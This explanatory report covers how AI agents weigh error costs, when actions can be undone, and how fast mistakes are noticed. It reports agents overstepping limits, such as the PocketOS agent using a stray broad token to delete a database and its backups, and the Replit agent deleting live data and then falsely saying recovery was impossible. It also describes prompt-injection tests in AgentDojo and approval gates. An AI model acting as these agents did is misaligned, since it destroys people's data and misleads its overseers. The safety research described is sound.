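Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and scaled the overall score from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 60.8% for the older GPT-5, but scored slightly lower overall (0.730 against 0.735). Sol was more willing to answer in general, and it refused only 62.4% of the questions that had no proper answer, while GPT-5 refused 79.6%. Sol gave about 1,060 more correct answers than GPT-5, but it also answered about 1,290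 more of the unanswerable questions. For example, when asked for the best treatment for a woman's hand tremors without being given a diagnosis, Sol named a drug.

The gap between the two scores is tiny and depends on the penalty for a needless refusal. Sol's ranking improves as that penalty rises, so a firm with few staff to handle unanswered questions could reasonably prefer Sol.

More reasoning made models better at answering and worse at refusing. The table compares two models with reasoning off and on.

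| | Correct when an answer exists | Correctly refused | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, off | 61.3% | 78.5% | 0.699 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 75.5% | 66.0% | 0.732 |
| MiMo V2.5, off | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |
| MiMo V2.5, on | 73.7% | 57.6% | 0.691 |

Luna gained overall, but raising its reasoning above the low setting brought no further gain. MiMo lost overall, and the two effects nearly cancelled for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus.

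The wording of the instructions also mattered. Telling the models they could refuse when they lacked information or confidence improved the scores of all four models tested. Telling them to first consider the consequences of a wrong answer, and to be more cautious when these were serious, worked better than this permission for only one of the four. General advice to weigh the consequences is therefore a weak substitute for stating the cost of an error.

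The benchmark's most doubtful feature is its use of model judges. Six of the seven judges are also among the 20 ranked models, so a model's own judgments of harm can affect the scale on which it is graded. As a check, 25 graduate students judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way, and their ranking correlated fairly closely with the models' ranking (0.71). But a ranking shows only which errors are worse, while the decision threshold depends on how much worse they are. Neither the students nor the models had any record of actual losses.

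The chosen costs also have odd effects. At the median cost of 2, the formula gives a threshold of zero, so a model should answer a question it knows is answerable even if its answer is almost certainly wrong. If it thinks there is an even chance that the question has no answer, then at the same cost it should refuse unless it is sure of its answer. The overall score therefore depends heavily on whether a model can spot unanswerable questions, and is a weaker measure of whether the model is more careful when more is at stake.

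### Wrong citations and needless abstentions

In legal research, a wrong citation can end up in a court filing, while a needless abstention wastes some of a lawyer's time. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested both errors with excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites an earlier case, and the model has to pick what that case held from five options. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right option with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was "none of these".

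The six ordinary language models still picked a holding in those items, at rates from 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini). When the right holding was on the list, each model abstained in fewer than 8% of items.

Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a holding in only 30% of the items that had no right one, but it also abstained in 26% of the items that had one. The published percentages imply that Jev made only about 30 fewer wrong citations than Gemini over the whole test, because it chose the wrong holding more often when the right one was available. It also abstained needlessly about 800 more times. Jev would be the better choice only if a wrong citation were at least about 25 times as bad as a needless abstention.

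Combining two models worked much better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider chose the same one, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of items. But the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is about one extra review for each wrong citation avoided, so the check is worthwhile if a wrong citation is slightly worse than an extra review. This count excludes reviews of flagged items whose right holding was missing from the list, so the actual workload would be higher.

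Demir tried cost ratios of 1, 5 and 10 but found no measured ratio for legal research. At a ratio of 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person.

Telling a model how confident it must be doesn't always stop it from answering too often either. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-14B to answer factual questions only if its confidence was above a stated threshold, either 65% or 85%. It answered 79% of a set of trivia questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. Under the study's scoring, which penalises mistakes more heavily at higher thresholds, it would have scored higher by answering nothing.

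The researchers then trained a separate model to judge which answers to release. This selector released 31% of the answers, of which 14.5% were wrong. A simpler filter, based on the original model's corrected confidence, released 20%, of which 23% were wrong. Some answers counted as wrong were correct but worded unexpectedly, though the selector still did better after a person checked some of them. But on a second set of questions, 43% of the answers the selector released were wrong, and it scored below a system that never answers. Training the original model itself to abstain gave results that varied too much between runs to show a benefit.

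### When nobody states the costs

The experiments with stated costs show whether a model can follow a given rule. They don't show which costs it assumes when its instructions contain none. A support agent's instructions, for example, may well describe the refund policy without saying how costly a mistake would be. The closest evidence is the implicit thresholds and the medical choices, which suggest that the assumed costs vary between models, change when the prompt includes a probability, and differ from the costs the model reports.

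The experiments also gave the models no tools that could change anything. The models chose from two or three replies, one of which was to escalate, and neither a mistake nor a review had any real effect. The results do not show whether a model that defers nearly every diagnosis would be as cautious 20 steps into a refund request from an impatient customer, or whether a model would consider the customer's losses if its operator had stated only the firm's.

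A bank can partly test this by replaying past cases with known outcomes and recording which ones the agent acts on. Under the earlier hypothetical refund costs, the agent should refund a fee when the probability that the bank owes it is at least one-third. If the replay shows that the agent refunds only when that probability exceeds 80%, it is behaving as though an undeserved refund were four times as bad as a withheld one, when the bank considers it half as bad. The bank would have to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or prompt, since either change can move the threshold.

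The bank can also have ordinary software weigh the costs instead of the model. The model sees only the evidence and gives a probability, so the costs can't distort its estimate. The software then compares that probability with a threshold the bank has set for the action. This loses any information the model's own choice would have added to its stated probability, but in the medical tests the stronger models' choices added little. The probability still has to be calibrated, and someone at the bank still has to decide what each mistake costs.

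## Which actions can be undone?

The cost of a wrong action depends largely on what staff can do about it afterwards. An action is reversible if they can restore the earlier state exactly, for example by putting back the old version of a file. It is compensable if they can't restore that state but can take a further step that makes good the loss at a bounded cost. For example, a traveller can cancel a flight booking, but the airline keeps a fee. An action is irreversible if staff can do neither.

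### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

- a complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action
- whoever is undoing the action can write that state back without anyone else's help
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

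The table applies them to four actions at an ordinary firm. The entries are judgements.

| Action | Is the earlier state on record? | Can the agent write it back? | Is the change still unseen outside? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a private file | Yes, if the software keeps old versions | Yes, with the same permission it used for the edit | Usually | Reversible |
| Refund a fee | Yes, in the ledger | Only if the bank may charge the fee again | Not once the customer has seen or spent the money | Compensable |
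| Send an email | Yes | No, because the recipient has a copy | No | Irreversible, though a correction may limit the harm |
| Delete a database table | Only if there is a backup | Only if the agent has permission to restore it | Perhaps not, if customers have already met errors | Reversible with a good backup, irreversible without one |

Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, count it as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count it as irreversible, as does Anthropic. The better classification depends on what the email contained. A correction and a small payment may be enough if it quoted the wrong fee, but no later message can undo the disclosure if it sent a customer's bank statement to a stranger. A firm that gives its email tool a single label will therefore misclassify some emails.

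### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into five Reversibility Classes, each with a suggested level of autonomy.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1 | Restorable | Writing back the recorded state, with all three conditions met | Act, then notify someone |
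| R2 | Compensable | A known further step, at a bounded and knowable cost | Ask, or act within a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unbounded effort; also covers changes to access, credentials, availability and physical things | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | No recovery is possible, as with disclosure or unrecoverable destruction | Never act alone |

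A call's worst effect determines its class, so a call that edits a private file and emails it to a customer is R4. The class can also depend on the details of the call, since the same database tool may read a record or delete it. Waghmare and Sufi's software checks these details against written rules and assigns R4 to any call it doesn't recognise. They fix the classes in advance. POLAR instead looks for undo steps when the agent makes a call, and blocks the call if it scores too low for reversibility.

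A firm can move some private file edits into R1 by saving a copy first. If the copy fails, the edit goes back to its original class. But a backup doesn't always justify more autonomy. If only an engineer can restore a deleted customer record, the deletion is R3, and the bank's agent would have to ask each time even though the repair takes a few hours.

The classes also don't reflect the size of an action. A mistaken refund of $30 and one of $30,000 may both be compensable. Waghmare and Sufi do not intend the classes to replace judgements of severity, and a compensable action can still do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

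### How far do labels agree?

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other software. They placed 62.1% of the tools in R0 (changes nothing), 21.5% in R4 (irreversible), and the remaining 16.4% in the three classes between. Of the 203 tools that can change something, they judged 115, or 57%, irreversible. These percentages are shares of the tools available, so they don't show how often agents use each kind.

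MCP also has its own labels that let a tool's maker mark it as read-only, destructive or able to reach outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes for the 481 tools whose labels they could find. The resulting class differed from the one in the registry for 118 tools, or 24.5%. The translation can never produce R2, because MCP has no label for actions that a firm can compensate for.

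For 61 tools, the MCP labels and the registry differ on whether the agent has to ask a person. Under the MCP labels, 20 of these would run without the approval that the registry requires, and 41 would need approval that the registry does not require. Ten tools were classified as read-only under the MCP labels but irreversible in the registry. If the registry is right, an agent that relied on the MCP labels could do permanent damage with a tool it treated as harmless.

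The registry may be wrong, however. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with AI help, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, rating 148 of them and agreeing with the registry on 75. Sufi gave 67 of the other 73 a higher class, meaning harder to undo. Agreement varied widely between classes.

| Class in the registry | Tools rated | Same class in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
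| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so it exaggerates the overall disagreement. If each class were weighted by its share of the registry, agreement would be about 74%. But the disagreement matters most for autonomy in R1, the only class in which an agent may change something and merely notify a person. The review moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to a class that requires approval or a budget.

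Some of these differences arise because the definitions leave questions open, such as whether an automatic notification to an outsider counts as disclosure. The review also wasn't independent, because Sufi is a co-author and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. At least one of the AI's suggestions overlooked that a tool could write to a file. The review therefore can't establish which set of labels is more accurate, but it does show that a "restorable" label isn't enough reason for a firm to let an agent use a tool alone.

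### What happened when researchers tried to undo things

A more direct test is to carry out an action, undo it and compare the result with the original. Waghmare and Sufi ran this test on text files, the version-control program Git, the database program SQLite and three web browsers. Undoing worked in the simplest cases. A saved copy restored the original file, and a standard Git command reversed an ordinary commit (a saved set of changes).

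The simple methods failed when someone else had made changes in the meantime. Suppose an agent saves a copy of a report at 9:00 and then wrongly edits the second paragraph. At 10:00 a colleague adds a fifth paragraph. At 11:00 someone notices the agent's mistake and restores the 9:00 copy, which removes both the mistake and the colleague's paragraph. Comparing the restored file with the 9:00 copy would not reveal the loss, because the two match. The researchers found this later-writer problem in all three programs they tested for it.

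| The agent's action | Later change by someone else | Simple undo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a file | Adds to another paragraph | Restore the saved copy | The later work is lost |
| Commits a change in Git | Commits another change | Go back one commit | The later commit is gone from the history and the agent's remains |
| Creates a database table | Adds a row to it | Delete the table | The later row is lost |

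A safer method is to undo the change only if nothing else has happened since, and otherwise call a person. In the tests this always preserved the later work, though it left the agent's mistake in place until someone dealt with it. A three-way merge can do better, because it compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only the agent's changes. This worked when the colleague had edited a different paragraph. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge made no change and left the decision to a person.

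Databases allow a similar precaution. If an agent changed a customer's credit limit from $500 to $800, the undo can set the limit back to $500 on condition that it is still $800. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, conditional updates like this restored the right value and left other rows unchanged. If someone had since changed the same value, the update did nothing.

Undo also failed in cases that involved no second person. When the agent committed a change during a merge of two versions of some code, the standard undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. Creating and then deleting one type of SQLite table left an empty internal table behind. This is harmless for most purposes, but the database has not returned exactly to its earlier state.

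The browser tests show that closing a tab can be harmless or lose a draft, depending on details that an agent can't see, such as how the page was built. The researchers typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich text editor, the kind with formatting. All three recovered the draft if the page had been saving each change on the computer.

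The researchers chose these cases to find weak points, so the results don't measure how often undoing fails in ordinary use. They are still a reason for a firm to test each undo procedure, including when something has changed since the agent's action, before relying on it to give an agent more autonomy.

### Would the classes have stopped harmful actions?

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs came from AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions planted in the material an agent reads can mislead it, and from the second version of τ-bench. Planted instructions appeared in 949 runs, and the other 1,209 were benign.

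The researchers compared two gates. A simple gate prompts a person before any call that changes something. The researchers' own gate uses the reversibility classes and tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read data, the gate treats any call that could send data outside as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

| | Simple gate | Gate with classes and tracking |
|---|---|---|
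| Harmful actions stopped for approval, out of 29 | 18 | 29 |
| Pauses in the 1,209 benign runs | 1,895 | 1,904 |

The researchers' gate stopped the 11 extra harmful actions only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. When they counted web visits as ordinary reading, it stopped 18, the same as the simple gate. The total of 29 also leaves out 18 of the 47 runs in which the planted instructions succeeded, because the researchers couldn't tie the success in those runs to a particular action.

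The benign runs give less reason to expect that reversibility classes will reduce interruptions. Both gates would have paused about 1.6 times per run. Saving a copy before file edits removed only one pause from the benign runs, because few of the calls were private file edits. About 96% of the pauses came in airline, retail and telecom tasks.

The replay also did not include a pre-approved budget for compensable actions, which might remove far more pauses by letting an agent make small refunds without asking. Recorded runs cannot show what the agent would have done after a pause, or whether a person would have approved the call.

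### Building actions so that staff can undo them

Reversibility is partly a matter of design, and engineers have several ways to improve it.

In a **preview**, the software shows what a call would do without carrying it out. A preview of a deletion might show that it would remove 4,000 records when the agent expected to remove one.

With a **staged commit**, the software holds an action and carries it out only after a check. If an email sits in an outbox for ten minutes, the sender can cancel it during that time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which staging external actions reduced irreversible mistakes.

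**Soft deletion** hides a record and erases it only after a set period, such as 30 days. Until then, one command restores it.

At PocketOS, one call deleted both the database and its backups. Credentials can let an agent restore from a backup but not delete one.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these methods in a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. The software blocks any action that has no undo, or replaces it with one that does. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Only one agent may change the system at a time, and it can run at most 20 commands before the software checks the result by adding up alerts, breaches of service targets and lost capacity. If the total is higher than before, another agent reverses the recorded changes, starting with the latest.

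This made the agents more effective as well as safer. On 13 repair problems, with GPT-4o as the model, the full system solved nine. When it could try again but not undo its failed attempts, it solved three, and with a single attempt it solved two. Failed repairs usually left the system being repaired in a worse state, which made the next repair harder. The full system took about 812 seconds per problem, compared with 73 for a single attempt.

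Chen and colleagues prove that the agents can't leave the system worse than they found it, but the proof assumes that every undo is perfect and that no other agent is making changes. They acknowledge that perfect undo is hard to achieve when an action affects outside services. They also judge whether the system is worse by only three measures, so a repair that silently deleted some customers' data could pass the check if it raised no alert.

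### Sagas

Some jobs need steps that no single system can reverse, such as bookings with several companies. The usual method for these is almost 40 years old. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, were looking for a way to run long database jobs without locking other users out until the end. They proposed splitting a long job into short steps, T1 to Tn, and writing a compensating step for each one that might need undoing. They called such a job a saga. The system then guarantees that it will either complete every step or, if it stops after step Tj, run

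T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1.

Each compensating step C cancels the effect of its own T, and the system runs them in reverse order.

Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline booking example shows how undoing a step can overwrite other people's later work. Suppose a flight has 100 reservations and the saga adds one, making 101. Two other customers then book, making 103. If the saga fails, restoring the count to 100 would erase the two later bookings. The compensating step should instead subtract one, leaving 102. They describe this as undoing the step "from a semantic point of view", because it cancels the saga's reservation without returning the database to its earlier state. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* later presented a theory with the same aim of preserving others' work.

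Compensating steps can fail too, and may have to be run again. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* therefore advises engineers to write them so that a second run has no further effect. Cancelling reservation number 5127 is safe to repeat, but repeating a step that subtracts one from the number of reservations would make the count wrong. Microsoft also warns that compensation is specific to each application, so a firm has to write and maintain a compensating step for each action it wants to cover.

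*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to language-model agents. In its main example, agents book flights, hotels and a train for a trip to Berlin and Cologne. Each booking has a matching cancellation, "with applicable fees" for flights. The software also records which bookings depend on each other, so if a flight is cancelled, it cancels the hotel but keeps unrelated bookings. Separate agents check each step, because a model may forget a constraint during a long task. For instance, when Chang and Geng told Claude 3.7 that a guest's flight was late, it rescheduled a family dinner in a way that left the oven unattended. The tests used planning problems like this one, so they don't show how well the cancellations would work with real airlines and hotels.

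The order of the steps affects how much a failed saga costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hotel is free to cancel, a train ticket costs $80 to cancel and a flight costs $200. Each booking has a 10% chance of failing, and the agent cancels everything if one does. If it books the flight, then the train, then the hotel, the expected loss is

0.9 × 0.1 × $200 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × $280 = $40.68.

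In the opposite order, the agent loses money only if the flight fails after the other two succeed, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × $80 = $6.48. An agent should generally leave the step that is hardest to undo until last.

A saga may also need to change because the user revises the instructions halfway through, a case that Zhai and colleagues studied. Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes what it can from that action onward, and continues from the point just before it. They compared this with undoing everything and starting again.

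| | Going back to the earliest conflict | Starting again |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the result, from 1 to 5 | 3.07 | 3.17 |
| Completed steps thrown away | 0.78 | 11.41 |
| Text processed by the models, in tokens | 136,800 | 116,600 |

The difference in quality could have been due to chance, and the method threw away 14.6 times fewer steps. It processed more text, so it doesn't save computing, but it leaves more real-world actions in place. The tools were simulated and every compensation worked, which won't be true of real bookings. Zhai and colleagues also point out that only better tools, not a better model, can reduce the cost of undoing an action the agent has already taken, for example by offering a cancellation where there was none.

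### Rewinding an agent does not rewind the world

Many agent programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's conversation and working state. After a crash, the operator can return the agent to a checkpoint and let it continue. But restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse changes to a bank's ledger or a customer's inbox, so the agent may have no record of an action whose effects remain.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how returning an agent to a checkpoint can lead to a double payment. An agent sends $500 to Bob, and the program crashes before the agent has finished. The software returns the agent to a checkpoint from just before the transfer. The agent has no record of having paid, so it pays again.

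Banks normally prevent this with reference numbers. If two requests carry the same number, the bank treats the second as a repeat and ignores it. An ordinary program would send the same number again, but a language model writes the request from scratch and may make up a new number, in which case the bank processes both payments and Bob receives $1,000.

In tests with a simulated bank, this happened in all 10 trials in which the researchers restored a checkpoint, and in none of 10 trials without one. The rate is high partly because they placed each checkpoint just before the payment. Still, they found user reports of repeated calls and related faults, including duplicate emails and charges, in 12 widely used agent programs.

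A firm can reduce the risk by having ordinary software create the reference number and keep it outside the checkpoint, so that a second attempt carries the same number. More broadly, Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible action. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log. If the call repeated an earlier payment, the agent would receive the bank's original reply and no money would move. If the recipient or amount had changed, the software would block the call until someone confirmed that it was a new action. They had not yet built this system, and the model's comparison could be wrong. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes Crab, a tool that also gives a restored agent saved replies so that it doesn't repeat finished work.

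Some newer systems also rewind the agent's surroundings. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's conversation and its working environment together, and keeps notes on what went wrong. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does the same and also separates lessons that still hold from facts that the rewind has made false. For example, an agent that picked up a key before the rewind should remember where the key is but not believe it still has it. This method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points on three sets of long tasks. It requires an environment that the software can copy and restore, such as a test system or a private set of files. It would not work on a bank's ledger, because a bank will not let a customer's agent restore it.

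*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, found that rollback was the rarest capability it looked for, and that even fewer systems could undo effects outside the system itself. Most of the systems it covers don't record which actions relied on a stored fact. A bank that discovers its agent has been using a wrong account number may therefore be unable to list the payments it needs to recover.

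*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews recent work on checkpoints and concludes that none of it removes the need to reconcile the agent's records with what outside services have already done. After rewinding an agent that makes payments, the software should check with the bank which payments went through before letting the agent make another.

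## How does the time taken to notice a mistake change its cost?

Staff can't reverse a mistake until someone notices it. Until then the harm continues, and the undo window, the period during which staff can still reverse the action, may close. This window might be ten minutes for an email waiting in an outbox and 30 days for a soft-deleted record. A bank statement sent to a stranger has no undo window.

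### A simple model

Let d be the damage per hour while a mistake stands, T_d the detection time and T_r the repair time. Let R be the repair bill and L the full loss if repair is no longer possible. One mistake then costs

- d × (T_d + T_r) + R if someone notices it within the undo window
- d × (T_d + T_r) + L if nobody does.

In the second case, T_r is the time the firm needs to resume operating without what it lost. The cost rises steadily with detection time and then jumps by L − R when the window closes.

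An agent may also repeat its mistake many times before anyone notices. The number of mistakes by then is

actions per hour × error rate × T_d.

The table applies this to two invented agents. One recommends products, and the other pays refunds.

| | Recommender | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | 10,000 | 100 |
| Error rate | 2% | 1% |
| Detection time | 1 hour | 720 hours (30 days) |
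| Mistakes before anyone notices | 200 | 720 |
| Loss per mistake | $0.05 | $80 |
| Total loss | $10 | $57,600 |

The recommender makes 200 mistakes an hour and the refund agent makes one, yet the refund agent loses 5,760 times as much money. Its hourly loss is eight times as large ($80 against $10), and its mistakes take 720 times as long to detect.

The formula multiplies the error rate by the detection time, so cutting either by the same factor saves the same amount. A daily check would cut the refund agent's detection time to 24 hours at most, and its loss to $1,920. A better model would have to make a thirtieth as many mistakes to save as much.

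The formula assumes that a fault has a starting point, such as a new version of the agent, and that the mistakes stop once someone notices. If the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong whatever anyone does, noticing one wrong refund won't prevent the next. In that case, faster detection helps only if staff can get the money back.

Suppose a fault makes an agent issue one wrong $80 refund every hour, and staff can recover each refund within seven days at a cost of $5 in staff time. If the firm notices the fault after seven days, it can recover all 168 wrong refunds for $840. If it notices after 30 days, it can still recover the latest 168, but it loses $80 on each of the other 552, which brings the total cost to $45,000. Each hour of delay therefore costs $5 during the first week and $80 after that.

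Even a single deletion can be expensive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent has a 0.1% chance of deleting the wrong database. If nobody can recover the data and its loss costs $500,000, the expected loss is $500 per deletion. If staff can restore it from a tested backup for $2,000, the expected loss is $2.

If nobody has tested the backup and it fails one time in ten, the expected loss is 0.001 × (0.9 × $2,000 + 0.1 × $500,000), or about $52. These figures leave out the damage while the database is down. At $1,000 an hour, a 30-hour outage would cost $30,000, which is 15 times the $2,000 cost of restoration.

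### Four reported data losses

Headlines about agents that delete data tend to report how fast the deletion was, which is often the least useful of the times involved. The table shows how long the other stages took in four widely reported losses, one of which was probably not caused by an agent.

| Incident | Time to destroy | Time to notice | Time to recover | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
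| Replit, July 2025 | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | A few days at most | Apparently nothing |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | 9 seconds | Within a day | About two days | Apparently no data, but over a day of clients' business |
| A developer's files, September 2026 | 103 seconds | As soon as the script finished | No known recovery | Up to 48,218 files |
| A Swedish television series, October 2026 | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Until 2027, by editing it again | The finished edit |

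In the first case, Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a service that writes software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr, the business community Lemkin founded.

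The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin ran a rollback anyway and got the data back. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, which reproduces an interview with Replit's chief executive, also reports that the data came back. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company’s Entire Database and Lies About it* wrongly states that there was no rollback option, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described one that covered database changes. The agent's false advice could still have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it until the undo window closed.

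An agent at PocketOS, a rental-software company, deleted the company's database and backups with a single call. The agent had searched local files and found an access token with broad permissions, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Someone had noticed the deletion by the next day, when PocketOS founder Jer Crane published a long account of it.

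*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) quotes Crane as saying that three months of reservations were gone, but adds that the company recovered its data two days later. The OECD entry reporting significant data loss is dated two days before Mallett's article, so it probably predates the recovery. Mallett wrongly states that Anthropic operates Cursor.

The chief executive of Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, helped restore the data within an hour of joining the online discussion, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). The source is weak, and it dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday. But if the one-hour figure is right, PocketOS spent most of its 30-hour outage waiting for someone who could restore the data, so noticing the deletion sooner would have done little to shorten the outage.

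The third case shows that immediate detection doesn't help when there is no other copy of the deleted files. A developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to refresh a test copy of a project. The agent wrote a script to delete the old copy, which contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. The script followed the junctions into the live project and deleted the files it found there. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the script's log listed 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy.

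The agent told the developer at once, but the script had already finished. The script had also damaged the project's local Git history, so Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The developer had no current copy elsewhere. The agent had already completed ten similar tasks without trouble, so its record gave no reason to expect a failure. All of this rests on one person's account in a Reddit post that has since disappeared, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes.

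A similar mistake two months earlier ended better. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent gave that database's address to a command that is meant for disposable databases and wipes them before use. It reset all 22 tables within ten minutes, then stopped and reported the damage itself. The developer had to rebuild the site, but backups and other sources still held most of the data. Both agents reported the damage within minutes, so the difference in outcome came from the surviving copies.

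Sometimes a copy survives the deletion, but not for long. On some drives, deleted files remain recoverable until new data overwrites them. Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, describes an agent that deleted everything in a Mac user's home folder. The Mac's drive automatically cleared the freed space before the user tried to recover anything.

The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* first reported the television case, which concerns the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished edit. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, put the loss at many hundreds of days' work, but noted that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown.

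*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and found that a person had deleted the series and a backup had failed. C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* also reports TV4's denial that AI was responsible. Other outlets had already spread the claim that AI deleted the series. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) repeats that claim in its text, although its subtitle gives TV4's explanation. TV4 investigated itself, but a named executive supports its account, and no named executive supports the AI claim.

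The raw footage survived, so editors could re-edit the series. TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027, a delay of at least 40 days. The delay would have been much the same if an agent had deleted the edit, because it resulted from the failed backup.

These four cases can't show how often agents destroy data. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, which sells data security software, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker's help. To estimate a rate, we would also need the number of tasks that agents completed safely.

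### When nobody notices for months

People soon notice a missing database because the programs that depend on it stop working. A false statement or an intrusion may not disrupt anything, so it can go unnoticed for longer.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

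In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The delays of two months in Philadelphia and about three months in Australia each include the time the developer took to notice the mistake and the time it then took to tell whoever was affected. The Australian figure runs from the breach to the notification, so we can't tell from it how long OpenAI was unaware of the breach.

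Once developers notice a mistake, they can stop the agent from repeating it. But the police can't discard a false lead, and a health service can't secure its portal, until someone tells them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer notices a breach after two days and reports it 80 days later. Faster detection would shorten the victim's wait by two days at most, while a rule requiring notification within three days of noticing would shorten it by 77.

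### What shortens detection

In September 2025, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners, published *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. The report argues that agents need monitoring while they work because their actions cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot's text usually causes harm only if a person acts on it. A summary by RWATimes (2026), under the same title, adds that agents work too fast for human oversight to keep up, so software has to do much of the monitoring.

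Madhulika Srikumar, who leads the organisation's AI safety programme, makes the related argument, in a co-written article for Tech Policy Press, that limits on what an agent may do stop only the failures somebody predicted, and that monitoring is needed to catch the rest. The PocketOS deletion was an unpredicted failure, since the agent found a token that nobody had meant it to use. Monitoring could have started the repair sooner, but it could not have interrupted the deletion.

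Firms have several ways to notice mistakes, and they suit different kinds of error.

Reconciliation means comparing two records that ought to agree. If a firm reconciles its refunds every night, an error that the check can catch goes unnoticed for at most 24 hours, and for 12 on average. Comparing the agent's log with the bank statement will reveal a refund that went out twice, but not one the agent should never have approved, because both records will include it. To catch that kind of error, the firm has to compare refunds with returned goods or valid claims. A nightly check would also be far too slow for trading, where Knight Capital's losses built up in 45 minutes.

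An alert goes off when a measurement leaves its usual range. This works well for large, sudden changes, such as a database that stops responding, but it would miss the refund agent's fault. If refunds arrive independently at about 100 an hour, the hourly count typically varies by about ten up or down, so one extra refund doesn't stand out.

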